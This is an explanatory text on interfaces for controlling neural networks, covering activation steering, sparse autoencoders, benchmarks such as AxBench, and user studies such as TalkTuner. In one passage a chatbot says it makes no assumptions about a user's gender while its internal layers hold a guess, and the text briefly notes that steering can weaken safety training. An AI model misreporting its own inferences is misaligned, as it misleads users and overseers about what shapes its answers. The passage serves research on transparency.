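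The hooks also give only partial control over the summary. Blocking a passage prevents the model from copying its words, but the part that writes the summary still reads the whole document, so the passage can influence the text in other ways, much as the unnamed units beside a concept bottleneck can influence a prediction. A separate model, trained to match summaries to documents, produces the red marks. It can therefore analyse sentences that Anna wrote herself, but it only estimates where a sentence came from and doesn't record what the summariser used.

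Gehrmann and colleagues did not test the program with users, but they learned a lot from building it. Their first model for the red marks had good accuracy, but the marks were not useful in the interface until they trained a much better model. The program wrote long summaries poorly because its training examples rarely had more than three sentences, so they let users add one sentence at a time. The program adds text only when the user presses a button or types an ellipsis, but it updates the red marks automatically because they can't overwrite the user's work.

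### Choosing among a model's alternatives

Hooks must be built into a model from the start, which makes the model harder to design and train. A later system, generAItor, works with decisions that a language model already makes. Spinner (2024) notes in *Visual, Interactive Deep Model Debugging* that most programs show only the finished text and hide the alternatives. Many models generate text by beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step.

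The generAItor display shows the whole tree of candidates from beam search with their probabilities, and users can follow another branch, edit the text and continue from there, or adapt the model itself. Suppose a model is continuing "The team won the". It gives "cup" a probability of 0.4 and "game" 0.35. The most likely next word after "cup" is "final", at 0.3, and after "game" it is "easily", at 0.6. Beam search therefore ranks "game easily" (0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21) above "cup final" (0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12), even though "cup" was the more likely first word. An ordinary display would show only "The team won the game easily", while generAItor would also show the "cup final" branch.

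The tree shows users how close the model came to writing something else, which a summariser with hooks doesn't. But it works word by word and doesn't explain the model's choices. Anna could pick a branch that mentions the polar ice caps if there was one, but she couldn't tell the model to avoid a whole paragraph. She could ask a current chatbot to do that, but it might not comply, whereas setting a hook to no makes copying impossible.

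### Making an edit permanent

Editing a concept, hook or branch normally affects a single output, so the user has to make the same correction again next time. *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) lets users correct how a network represents a whole class. The program cuts training images into patches, groups similar patches into visual concepts, and draws a graph for each class, with the four most important concepts as nodes and the relationships between them as edges. A second network learns to imitate the original one using only these graphs, so the program can show how much each node and edge contributed to a decision.

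Users can replace a node or add and remove edges. In the example, the original network confused three types of aircraft carrier. In one graph, the user replaced a piece of background with the ship's "island", the tower on its deck. In another, the user replaced the edge of the deck with the hull number. The second network then trains on the edited graphs. Distillation transfers what it learns to the original network, which trains to match the second network's probabilities for the three carriers and its own earlier probabilities for the other 27 classes.

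Accuracy on the three carriers rose from 69%, 71% and 59% to 74%, 76% and 66%. The same procedure with unedited graphs produced no improvement, so the gain seems to come from the edits rather than the extra training. Average accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. But each class had only 70 test images, so the improvement is three to five more correct answers for each type of carrier.

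## Steering a model through its activations

Activation steering works on a finished model because it needs no concept layers or hooks. A program pauses the network at one layer, changes the activations there, and then runs the remaining layers as usual. The weights stay the same, so the user can remove the change at any time. But the program needs access to the model's internals, so in practice outsiders can only steer models with public weights.

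A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Most researchers steer the model by changing this list. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model used in many of these experiments, the list has 2,304 numbers.

### Finding a direction and adding it

Steering usually follows one formula:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction that stands for a property such as formal tone, and α sets the strength. The simplest way to find v is to run the model on texts that have the property and texts that lack it, average the activations of each group, and subtract:

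v = mean of h (with the property) − mean of h (without it)

Suppose a layer has only two numbers. Its activations average (3, 1) on formal emails and (1, 1) on casual ones, so v = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The model is about to sign off a casual email, and its activation is (1, 1). The later layers double the first number, subtract 3, and convert the result into a probability of writing "Sincerely" rather than "Cheers". Here the result is −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. Steering with α = 0.5 changes the activation to (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (2, 1). The result rises to 1 and the probability to 0.73, so the email will probably end formally even though the prompt didn't ask for that.

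Another candidate for v is the weight vector w of a linear probe. The probe computes the probability that a text is formal as 1/(1 + e^−(w·h)), and training adjusts w in the same way as the hockey classifier's weights. TCAV uses such a direction to calculate how a small step along it would change a score, while a steering program moves the activations along it.

### Sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods need labelled examples of the property. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels, by learning to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a large collection. It consists of an encoder and a decoder, which training adjusts to reduce a loss:

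z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder computes z, a list with one number per component. Each row of W_enc acts as a detector, much like a probe, and b_enc shifts the point at which each detector responds. The function σ sets negative results to zero. In the autoencoders Google published for Gemma 2, it sets anything below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder builds ĥ, a copy of the activation, by multiplying each column of W_dec by the matching number in z, summing the results, and adding a constant, b_dec.

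The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the copy and the original. The second adds up the numbers in z, so every active component increases the loss, and λ sets by how much. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) also keeps every column of W_dec at length 1. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate.

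Suppose the activation is (1.9, 2.4) and the columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two components at 1.9 and 2.4 copies the activation exactly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.43. Using only the third, at 3, gives (1.8, 2.4), with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.3, for a total of 0.31. Training minimizes this total, so it leads to using one component instead of two when the fit is nearly as good. This matters because a network represents more concepts than it has units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B may have 16,000 components for the 2,304 numbers in each activation, which leaves room to separate the concepts.

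Any column of W_dec can serve as v. A program can also set a component of z to a fixed value, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do in *Steering LLMs?*. The program computes the part of the activation that the copy missed, here (0.1, 0), changes the component, rebuilds the activation, and adds the missing part back. Raising the third component from 3 to 6 gives (3.6, 4.8) + (0.1, 0) = (3.7, 4.8), which is the same as adding 3 times the third column of W_dec to the original activation.

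The components have no names at first, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate each one most strongly and writes a label for what those texts have in common.

### How hard to push

In the email example, α = 0.1 raises the probability of "Sincerely" only to 0.35, so "Cheers" is still more likely. With α = 10, the activation is (21, 1), far from anything the later layers received in training, and the model may write "Sincerely" over and over. Real models behave similarly. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, steered Gemma 2 with a component for hair while it continued "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes, exactly as it did without steering. At the best strength, it wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and at high strength, it repeated the word "hair".

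The right value of α depends on the model, because activations differ in size between models. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) measured the average length of the activations at the layers they steered and set the range of steering strengths accordingly.

| Model | Average length of an activation | Strengths tested |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | −1,000 to 1,000 |
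| Gemma 2 2B | 772 | −400 to 400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35 | −10 to 10 |

A strength of 100 would be small relative to Qwen's activations but almost three times the length of Llama's. The usable range also varies within a model. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that the strength a component needs grows with depth. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the components tested at layer 20 did not respond at any strength in the range, compared with 46% at layer 36.

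The strength doesn't have to stay constant. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steady steering made models repeat single words when solving mathematical problems, and let the strength fade after each token t:

αₜ = α × (1/(1 + ωt))^k

With α = 600, ω = 1 and k = 3, the steering strength is 600 for the first token, 75 for the second and less than 1 by the ninth. The steering starts the model on a step-by-step solution and then fades. This suits behavior that only needs to be started, but not a tone, which has to last for the whole reply.

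Breakdown is also easy to miss. Researchers often check steered text automatically for loops and odd lengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found settings where these checks detected no breakdown, although the variety of words had fallen to a third of normal. Some published ranges may therefore be too wide.

### AxBench

By 2025 there were many steering methods but few fair comparisons between them. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested these methods in *AxBench* on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two sizes of Gemma 2. They generated 144 training examples for each concept. The steered model had to follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its replies.

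Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a reply with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero, as it is for a reply that only repeats "hair". The researchers used half of the instructions to choose the best steering strength for each concept and tested it on the other half.

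They also measured how well most methods could detect a concept in a text, using the area under the curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For comparison, they prompted and fine-tuned the models. Full fine-tuning retrains all the weights, while LoRA trains a small addition to them.

| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | not tested | 0.676 |
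| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder component | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

In AxBench, asking the model for the concept in a prompt worked best, and sparse autoencoders did worse than difference of means, which just subtracts one average activation from another. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller model to nearly 1.1 on the larger one, while the score for difference of means hardly changed. Prompting's lead over the simple methods could well be greater on today's far larger models, which AxBench didn't test.

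The test somewhat disadvantaged the autoencoders. Its 500 concepts came from labels that a language model had written for the autoencoders' components, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of the poor scores reflect poor labels.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

The linear probe detected concepts almost perfectly but was nearly useless for steering, partly because a detector has to cancel out other features that would distort its reading. Suppose a layer's first number is formality plus length, and its second is length alone. The only way to read formality is to subtract the second number from the first, so the best probe has weights of (1, −1). But the model represents one more unit of formality as (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) instead lowers length by one unit, and because the first number still rises by 1, formality rises by two. The email therefore gets shorter as well as more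 formal. The difference of means would give the right direction here, provided that the formal and casual examples were equally long.

Jørgensen and Hansen make the same point about sparse autoencoders. They take their steering directions from the decoder because it generates, whereas the encoder detects.

A direction can also track something in the input that has little influence on what the model writes next. Arad and colleagues distinguish input features, whose activity follows particular words in the text, from output features, which make particular words more likely. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Strongly increasing its activity mostly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". In both sizes of Gemma 2 they tested, input features were common in the early layers and output features in the late ones, and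 few features were both.

### Choosing and training better directions

Arad and colleagues concluded that AxBench had used the wrong components. They score a component by turning it up while the model continues a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and checking whether the words it points towards become more likely. On the larger Gemma model, keeping only high-scoring components raised the steering result from the 0.191 AxBench reported to 0.546 at one layer, and from the 0.140 it reported to 0.470 at the other.

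They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but selection accounts for only part of it, because their run without selection had already reached 0.293 and 0.387. Selection also removes concepts. In one test, even a lenient threshold discarded about 60% of the components, and a user who wanted one of those would need another method.

Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They matched components to the tags that people gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites on subjects from cooking to law. Steering with the relabelled components scored close to LoRA on several of the sites but below prompting. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and think it is more useful for research than for products.

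Other work suggests that the ranking of simple methods depends on the task. Xie found that a difference of means made Gemma write valid JSON, a data format, 98% of the time, compared with 44% for the best single component. Components did better on mathematical problems. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, combined many components. On Llama 2 7B, this changed the sentiment of a text 60% of the time, compared with 45% for the difference of means and 48% for a probe. Adding components with similar directions to the best ones raised the success rate to 63%.

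A difference of means can go wrong when the two groups of examples differ in more than one way. If most of the formal emails had been about contracts, v might have been (2, 1) instead of (2, 0), and steering would have added legal vocabulary along with the formal tone. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) filters out such additions by comparing the target group with several others. The method measures the average squared distance of the target's activations from a common centre along each possible direction, then subtracts a multiple of the same figure for the other groups. Suppose that figure is 4 for the target and 1 for the others along the formality axis, and 3 for both along the contracts axis. With a multiple of 1, the differences are 3 and 0, so the method keeps the formality axis and discards the contracts axis, which turns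 (2, 1) back into (2, 0).

To test this, they drew about 90% of the training examples from one topic. The unfiltered direction's AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered one scored 0.543. Removing the topic by hand, which requires knowing what it is, gave 0.583. In their main comparison, the filtered direction beat all six other steering methods on three models, and 23 human raters ranked the main methods in the same order as the automatic judge. On AxBench itself, prompting scored higher than the filtered direction on every model, with 1.03 against 0.84 on the larger Gemma.

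Some trained methods do score higher than prompting on AxBench, and one of the strongest works by imitating it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. So they let the push depend on the activation:

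h' = h + α × max(0, w·h + b) × v

A token gets a push only if the small detector w·h + b responds to it. Training uses only cases where the prompt worked, and adjusts w, b and v at every layer until the activations match those under the prompt. On the larger Gemma model, this method scored 1.120, against 1.075 for prompting. On the smaller one, it scored 0.871 against 0.731, but the replies became noticeably less relevant.

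The method still needs a prompt that works, at least for training, and it reproduces the effect of some instructions poorly. The larger Gemma followed formatting rules 86% of the time with a prompt, 72% with the best steering, and 93% with both. In Xie's tests, steering towards lower-case text worked 96% of the time, while prompting for it worked only 80% of the time. Steering seems most useful as a supplement to prompting, for instructions that a model follows unreliably.

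### Most components steer poorly

*Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) measured how precisely each autoencoder component could change the output of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only 10 to 15% of the components were steerable, about the same share as for the network's own units. But an autoencoder has many more components than there are units in the layer it is trained on, so it still provided thousands of additional controls.

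Suppressing some of a model's components can help remove shortcuts. Joseph and colleagues used this approach to improve CLIP's results on Waterbirds, which tests whether a model relies on the background to identify a bird, and on images containing written words that mislead the model about the content. A related method in *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) raised CLIP's image classification accuracy without using any labels, though it helped a larger version of the model less.

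The figures for language models are no better. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tested components of a very small model and judged that steering moved the text towards a component's label 6.3% of the time. Penalising large weights during training raised this to 13.0%. The penalty also removed about 90% of the components, and Jedryszek and Crook attribute the improvement mainly to this pruning.

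Without the penalty, fewer than 2% of the autoencoder's components reappeared across three training runs, compared with about 35% with it. A user who relies on a particular control could therefore lose it after retraining.

Many components are also too narrow to be worth steering. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) describe one that responds to "The" at the start of a sentence. They attribute this narrowness to training that treats every token separately, so they add a loss term that encourages some components to stay similar from one token to the next. These components follow the subject of a passage more closely than those of an ordinary autoencoder.

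### What a label leaves out

A label written from the texts that activate a component describes when the component is active, which may not be what it causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a component in Qwen that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model explained that it was only an AI. When they asked the model about its identity, 87.5% of its replies contained such a disclaimer. When they turned the component up to a strength of 500, the model began to answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at 1,000 the disclaimers were gone, although anyone going by the label would have expected more of them.

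Only a minority of the philosophical replies were fully coherent, so part of the result may be due to the model's output breaking down. The evidence from Gemma is cleaner because its text remained coherent by every measure the researchers used. When they turned a similar component down to −200, the disclaimer was replaced by text written in the first person plural ("we").

Xie also found that a component's label doesn't reliably predict its effect. Of three components with labels related to JSON, one produced valid JSON 44% of the time, another 26%, and the third never did. Two components with labels about things such as audio and punctuation made the model write in lower case more than 90% of the time. Better labels alone don't solve the problem. Jedryszek and Crook found a correlation of only 0.06 between the quality of a component's label and its success in steering, or 0.14 with their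 penalty. Someone choosing a component from a list should therefore try it at several strengths before trusting its label.

### Side effects

A direction for one concept usually overlaps with others, so steering along it also changes behaviour the user didn't choose to change. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2. Besides the strength of the concept, they measured fluency, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and other behaviour, and averaged how much each method worsened them.

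On both models, any form of activation steering that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had a larger average loss. This includes Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which had beaten prompting on AxBench's narrower score. On the larger Gemma, it raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on measures rescaled to a common range. Losses generally grew with strength. The comparison doesn't rule out steering for someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give, but that person should expect a larger average loss.

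Weak steering sometimes improved unrelated abilities. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, these gains disappeared or turned into losses, which suggests that the concepts overlap and that the changes don't come from disturbance alone.

The side effects were often worse in other languages. On the smaller model, a difference of means strengthened the concept by 0.31 points in English and by the same amount on average across Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. But relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 and 0.58. A user who tested the control only in English would have seen less than half of the loss that occurred in the other languages. With prompting, relevance fell by 0.11 points in English and 0.20 in the other languages, and fluency barely fell.

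Controls that are harmless alone can interfere with one another when combined. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three components in Qwen, related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When they suppressed all three, the sentences stayed grammatical, but placeholders replaced the ingredients and tools.

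Suppressing three components disturbs the activations more than suppressing one, so the researchers also tried random directions that disturbed them as much as suppressing all three. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 replies when they suppressed the three components and in 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions. The damage therefore depended on which directions they combined, and testing each component separately would not have revealed it.

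Steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when that isn't the aim.

Steering a model's queries instead of its residual stream may reduce the damage. Queries are the numbers that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. When Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered them, the probabilities of the next word changed much less than they did with residual stream steering at the same success rate. They tested this on path-finding puzzles, feedback for students and truthful answers, so it is unclear how far the advantage extends to other uses.

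### Traits of character

Tone and topic are fairly easy to ask for in a prompt. Users may also care about broader traits, such as whether a model flatters them. Chen and colleagues (2025) developed an automatic way to find directions for such traits, which they call persona vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte describe the procedure:

1. For a given trait, the program writes 20 questions for finding the direction and another 20 for testing it, along with five instructions to show the trait and five to show its opposite.
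2. The model answers each question several times under each instruction.
3. A language model rates how strongly each answer shows the trait and how coherent it is, and the program drops answers that are incoherent or didn't follow the instruction.
4. The difference between the average activations of the two groups is the persona vector.

Heyman and Vandeputte tested several kinds of steering on three of these traits: evil, sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) and hallucination (making things up). The table gives the average trait rating out of 100 when steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones.

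| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Persona vector at one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, equal push at every token | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained to imitate prompting, push varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The original vectors had a much weaker effect than a prompt when answers were equally coherent. Allowing less coherent answers raised the vectors' ratings to between 46 and 75. With training, steering matched or slightly exceeded prompting on the Llama models and clearly exceeded it on Qwen. Training at every layer mattered most, and varying the steering from token to token made little further difference. All of these figures measure how well a method adds a trait. A method that adds traits well may still fail to remove one, which is what a user tired of flattery wants.

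Xenos and colleagues extended the approach to basic emotions and the Big Five personality traits that psychologists commonly use, such as extraversion and agreeableness. When answers had to be fluent and relevant, their method reached a personality rating of 82 out of 100 on the larger Gemma model, compared with 77 for a plain difference of means and 70 for prompting. For emotions, the ratings were 89, 79 and 77. On Qwen3-8B, their method beat prompting on personality by only half a point.

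They also steered 20-turn conversations, since a character that fades after a few replies would be of little use. The other steering methods drifted as the conversation went on. The filtered direction kept both the trait and the fluency, and by the end it did about as well as a standing instruction given at the start.

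## What people do with controls over a model's internal state

In most steering experiments so far, researchers or programs chose the setting, and another program graded the result. A control for users must also let them find the right setting, notice what it changes, and get output that suits them better than what they could get by typing a request. Only a few studies have let people try such controls, and most had fewer than 20 participants.

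### A dashboard for a chatbot's guess about its user

Chatbots adjust their answers to the kind of person the user seems to be, and users rarely know what the model has inferred about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a program that displays four of these inferences next to the conversation: age, gender, education and socioeconomic class. It shows the model's confidence in each as a percentage, which the user can fix at 0% or 100% before regenerating the answer. The chatbot is Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta.

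The percentages come from linear probes. Training them required conversations with users whose age, gender and so on were known. The team found no suitable collection, so they had language models play the users, which produced 13,900 conversations. The team dropped a non-binary category because the resulting classifiers confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

The team trained two probes for each attribute. To train the reading probe, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to a conversation and used the model's activations at the sentence's last word. To train the control probe, they used the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model answers. Either probe's weights can also serve as a steering direction, which the program adds to the activations at ten of the model's layers.

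To test the steering, the team wrote 30 questions for each attribute. One asked how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards a different group each time, such as adolescents and then older adults. The team then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

| Attribute | Reading probe: detection | Control probe: detection | Reading probe: steering | Control probe: steering |
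|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Class | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

For each attribute, the probe that was better at detection was again worse at steering. TalkTuner therefore uses reading probes for the display and control probes for the buttons.

Success rates of 0.93 to 1.00 mean that the answers changed in ways GPT-4 associates with each group. A chatbot that produces crude stereotypes would also score well on this test, so the rates don't show that the answers became more useful. Some changes also affected factual claims. When asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

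Asking the chatbot what it had guessed worked much less well than using the probes. It named the user's gender correctly in only 10% of conversations. In 88% it replied that it could not make assumptions, so a user who relied on its answer would have concluded that it had made no guess. When the team made it complete the sentence "I think the gender of this user is", it was right 86% of the time. In one example, the middle layers pointed to the right gender, and the last two layers replaced it with something noncommittal.

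The probes also worked on text by real people, though less well. On comments by 3,044 Reddit users of known gender, the reading probe was 85% accurate and the control probe 70%, with both genders counted equally.

### What people found with TalkTuner

Chen and colleagues asked 19 people to plan a trip, an exercise routine and an outfit for a party. Each person used an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard without controls for another, and the full dashboard for the third. All had used chatbots before, and 16 were students or researchers.

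After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was correct about 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. (The team did not ask participants about their class.) Averaged over all turns, including early ones when the model had little information about the user, it was correct 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The size of that gap is uncertain because the study had only eight men and eleven women, but some of the women also expressed frustration in the interviews. One said she was a little offended by "how it feels to not be understood".

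The dashboard could be wrong about a user and still accurately show how the model was treating them. One man who kept getting suggestions for dresses saw that the dashboard listed him as female. Chen and colleagues saw several such cases. Users who check the dashboard only against the facts of their own lives may therefore dismiss it when it best explains the model's responses.

Almost half of the participants used the controls to look for bias, and found it. One had asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when he set his class to low. Another noticed that answers became much shorter after changing the education or class setting. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One of them, a woman, was sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Another participant asked the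 chatbot, "why didn't you recommend hiking when I said I was a girl?"

Someone who regenerates a single answer can't tell whether the difference is typical, so these reports are only leads to investigate. But the researchers had not anticipated the shortened holiday, and their own test questions would probably not have revealed it. Users are well placed to find such problems because they try the settings on requests they care about.

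Not all participants wanted the bias removed. The man who was offered dresses would have welcomed a conventional answer for men. Whether a chatbot should tailor advice to gender at all is a question of values, and a switch lets each user decide, but only for their own conversations.

The dashboard also made some participants uneasy. Five described the chatbot's guesses about them as uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy, including targeted advertising. One pointed out that a poor person might dislike having to set their own class to "low". Participants still strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.11 on a scale of 1 to 7) and to have the buttons (6.00). One said that if the model of her was always there, she would "rather see it and be able to adjust it". Participants were also significantly more willing to use the dashboard again than the ordinary chat window.

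Participants' trust in the chatbot sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Ten participants linked their trust to whether the chatbot's guesses about them were right, and discovering stereotyped answers often lowered trust. Trust should arguably respond to evidence this way, but the study did not test whether participants became better at telling good advice from bad.

### Three ways to set a preference

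TalkTuner corrects a model's assumptions about a person. Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026) instead steered a model towards people's preferences, such as for cheap or expensive restaurants. *Steerable Chatbots* was presented in November 2026 at UIST, a conference on user interfaces. The method is meant for first conversations, when a chatbot has no record of the user's tastes, and for people who can't easily put their tastes into words.

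They compared three interfaces with an ordinary chatbot:

- With the slider, the user sets the steering strength from −100 (budget) to 100 (luxury) and can move it at any time.
- With calibration, the user first compares pairs of answers generated at different strengths. Suppose answer A uses −50 and answer B uses 50. If the user slightly prefers B, A moves to the midpoint, 0. If the user then slightly prefers A, B moves to 25. After two or three rounds, the program averages the two strengths, here 12.5, and keeps the result for the whole conversation.
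- With learning, the program adjusts the strength after each message. A complaint that the suggestions are too expensive moves it towards budget. The chat displays the current value.

The researchers tested five models and chose Gemma 2 9B because it was the only one in which typed preferences significantly changed how expensive the suggestions were. With the others, users could not have relied on typing to correct a bad setting.

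Fourteen people rated their own preferences from 1 to 10 and then used all four chatbots, each for a different task: choosing gifts, a holiday, a restaurant or recipes. To measure how luxurious a reply was, the researchers converted it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with reviews of expensive and cheap businesses on the website Yelp:

effect = similarity to luxury reviews − similarity to budget reviews

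A reply with similarities of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.2. The holiday, restaurant and recipe tasks used other pairs of reviews, such as reviews of touristy and hipster places. The table shows how these scores correlate with the steering strength and with the preferences people had stated beforehand.

| Interface | Correlation of replies with steering strength | Correlation of replies with stated preference | People who rated it highest for future use |
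|---|---|---|---|
| Slider | 0.54 | 0.46 | 6 |
| Calibration | 0.04 | 0.59 | 3 |
| Learning | 0.40 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Prompting only | no steering | 0.11 | 0 |

The figures for learning and for prompting in the second column were not statistically significant. The slider and calibration matched people's stated tastes better than prompting did, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A correlation of 0.46 among 14 people would not be significant, so the analysis must have counted each reply separately, even though replies from the same conversation tend to be similar. Also, only three or four people used each interface for each task.

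The baseline, which Bo and colleagues themselves call a naive chatbot, was also weak. Participants who used it could only type and got no help with describing their preferences. A current commercial model might ask about their budget before suggesting anything.

### When users overrule the setting

In the table, the replies under calibration matched people's preferences best, even though the calibrated strength had almost no relation to the replies. One participant's conversation suggests why. Calibration set the strength to −75, strongly towards budget, for someone who wanted expensive gifts. The participant kept asking for better things ("how about reputable or designer options"), and the replies moved towards luxury despite the setting.

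If several people did this, the replies would end up near what they wanted and far from what the program had set. Bo and colleagues conclude that users can keep control by typing when steering goes wrong. That also means calibration can't fully explain the 0.59, but typing alone doesn't either, since people with the ordinary chatbot could type the same things and reached only 0.11. Perhaps comparing pairs of answers made people more aware of what they wanted, and so better at asking for it. The study can't separate this from chance.

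Better matching did not significantly raise satisfaction on average. The four chatbots also did not differ significantly in how much control people felt they had or in how likely people were to use the chatbots again. People did expect all three steered versions to remember their preferences better than the ordinary one.

People disagreed strongly about which steered version they preferred, which the averages don't show. Everyone gave their highest rating for future use to one of the steered versions, which would happen only about 2% of the time if people picked among the four chatbots at random. Bo and colleagues also found that people were more satisfied with their favourite than with the ordinary chatbot, but choosing the favourite after seeing the ratings makes such a difference more likely.

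The interviews help explain the split. Those who liked the slider wanted to set one thing and discuss the rest, which one person compared to "drawing a box" around what they wanted to explore. Others preferred to "just dump my thoughts" and let the program work out the setting. Among those who disliked having the program do this, one found the displayed percentage "judgy" and another ignored it. Someone else doubted that a number on the slider meant the same to the chatbot as to them. Calibration avoids this problem because people choose between actual answers. One participant compared it to an eye test.

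People also disagreed about how long a preference should last. One thought theirs would hold for a whole conversation, another said that people can change their minds suddenly, and a third wanted separate settings for work and private life. A single control therefore seems unlikely to suit everyone, even for a simple preference such as the price of dinner.

### Testing a suspicion by turning a component off

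Professionals can use similar controls to find out why a model made a mistake. SemanticLens, the tool in *From Attribution to Action*, applies a sparse autoencoder to CLIP, the model that matches images with text, and lets the user work in four steps:

1. The user picks an image and sees the model's prediction.
2. The tool lists the components that contributed most, each with a label and example images.
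3. The user forms a hypothesis about which component caused the mistake.
4. The user moves that component's slider, and the tool runs the prediction again.

The attribution in the second step is gradient times input, applied to components rather than to words or pixels. The slider has a value m between −1 and 1 and changes the component's activation a to

a' = a × (1 + m)

If the activation is 3, moving the slider to −1 removes the component, and moving it to 1 doubles the activation to 6. The attribution relies on a slope, which describes only small changes. It may not predict the effect of removing the component entirely, as with the unit that responded to "ice" and "score" together, so the fourth step tests that effect directly.

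In an example from *From Attribution to Action*, the model classified a picture of a female doctor as a nurse with 53% probability and as a doctor with 42%. The component "stethoscope" had an attribution of 20.6, and "woman" had only 7.1. Turning off "woman" lowered the probability of nurse to 5% and raised that of doctor to 85%. The attributions alone would not have made it obvious how much the prediction depended on "woman".

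Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers tried the tool in sessions of about 40 minutes. Only one had used steering before. In the first task, words or letters in the picture caused the model to misclassify it, for example as a zebra instead of a banana. In the second, the model assigned women lower-status jobs, such as secretary instead of chief executive. For each task, participants started with only the list of components and then got the sliders as well.

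All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks. They needed an average of 2.1 attempts for the first task and 1.5 for the second. (The paper's table gives 1.3 for the second, but the individual figures average 1.5.) Seven worked mainly by turning suspicious components down, and only two turned helpful ones up. The tool may have encouraged this, because it ranks components by how much they contributed to the wrong answer.

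Participants' reasons for trusting the explanations also changed. With only the list, two expressed strong trust, both because the explanation looked plausible. One of them found it "very consistent with what I saw". With the sliders, six based their trust on how the model responded to their changes, which the same participant called "a kind of verification of my hypothesis". A change in the output is much better evidence than plausibility, since people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. But it only covers one image, and three participants pointed out that a fix for one image might not carry over to others.

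### Why a perfect success rate is weak evidence

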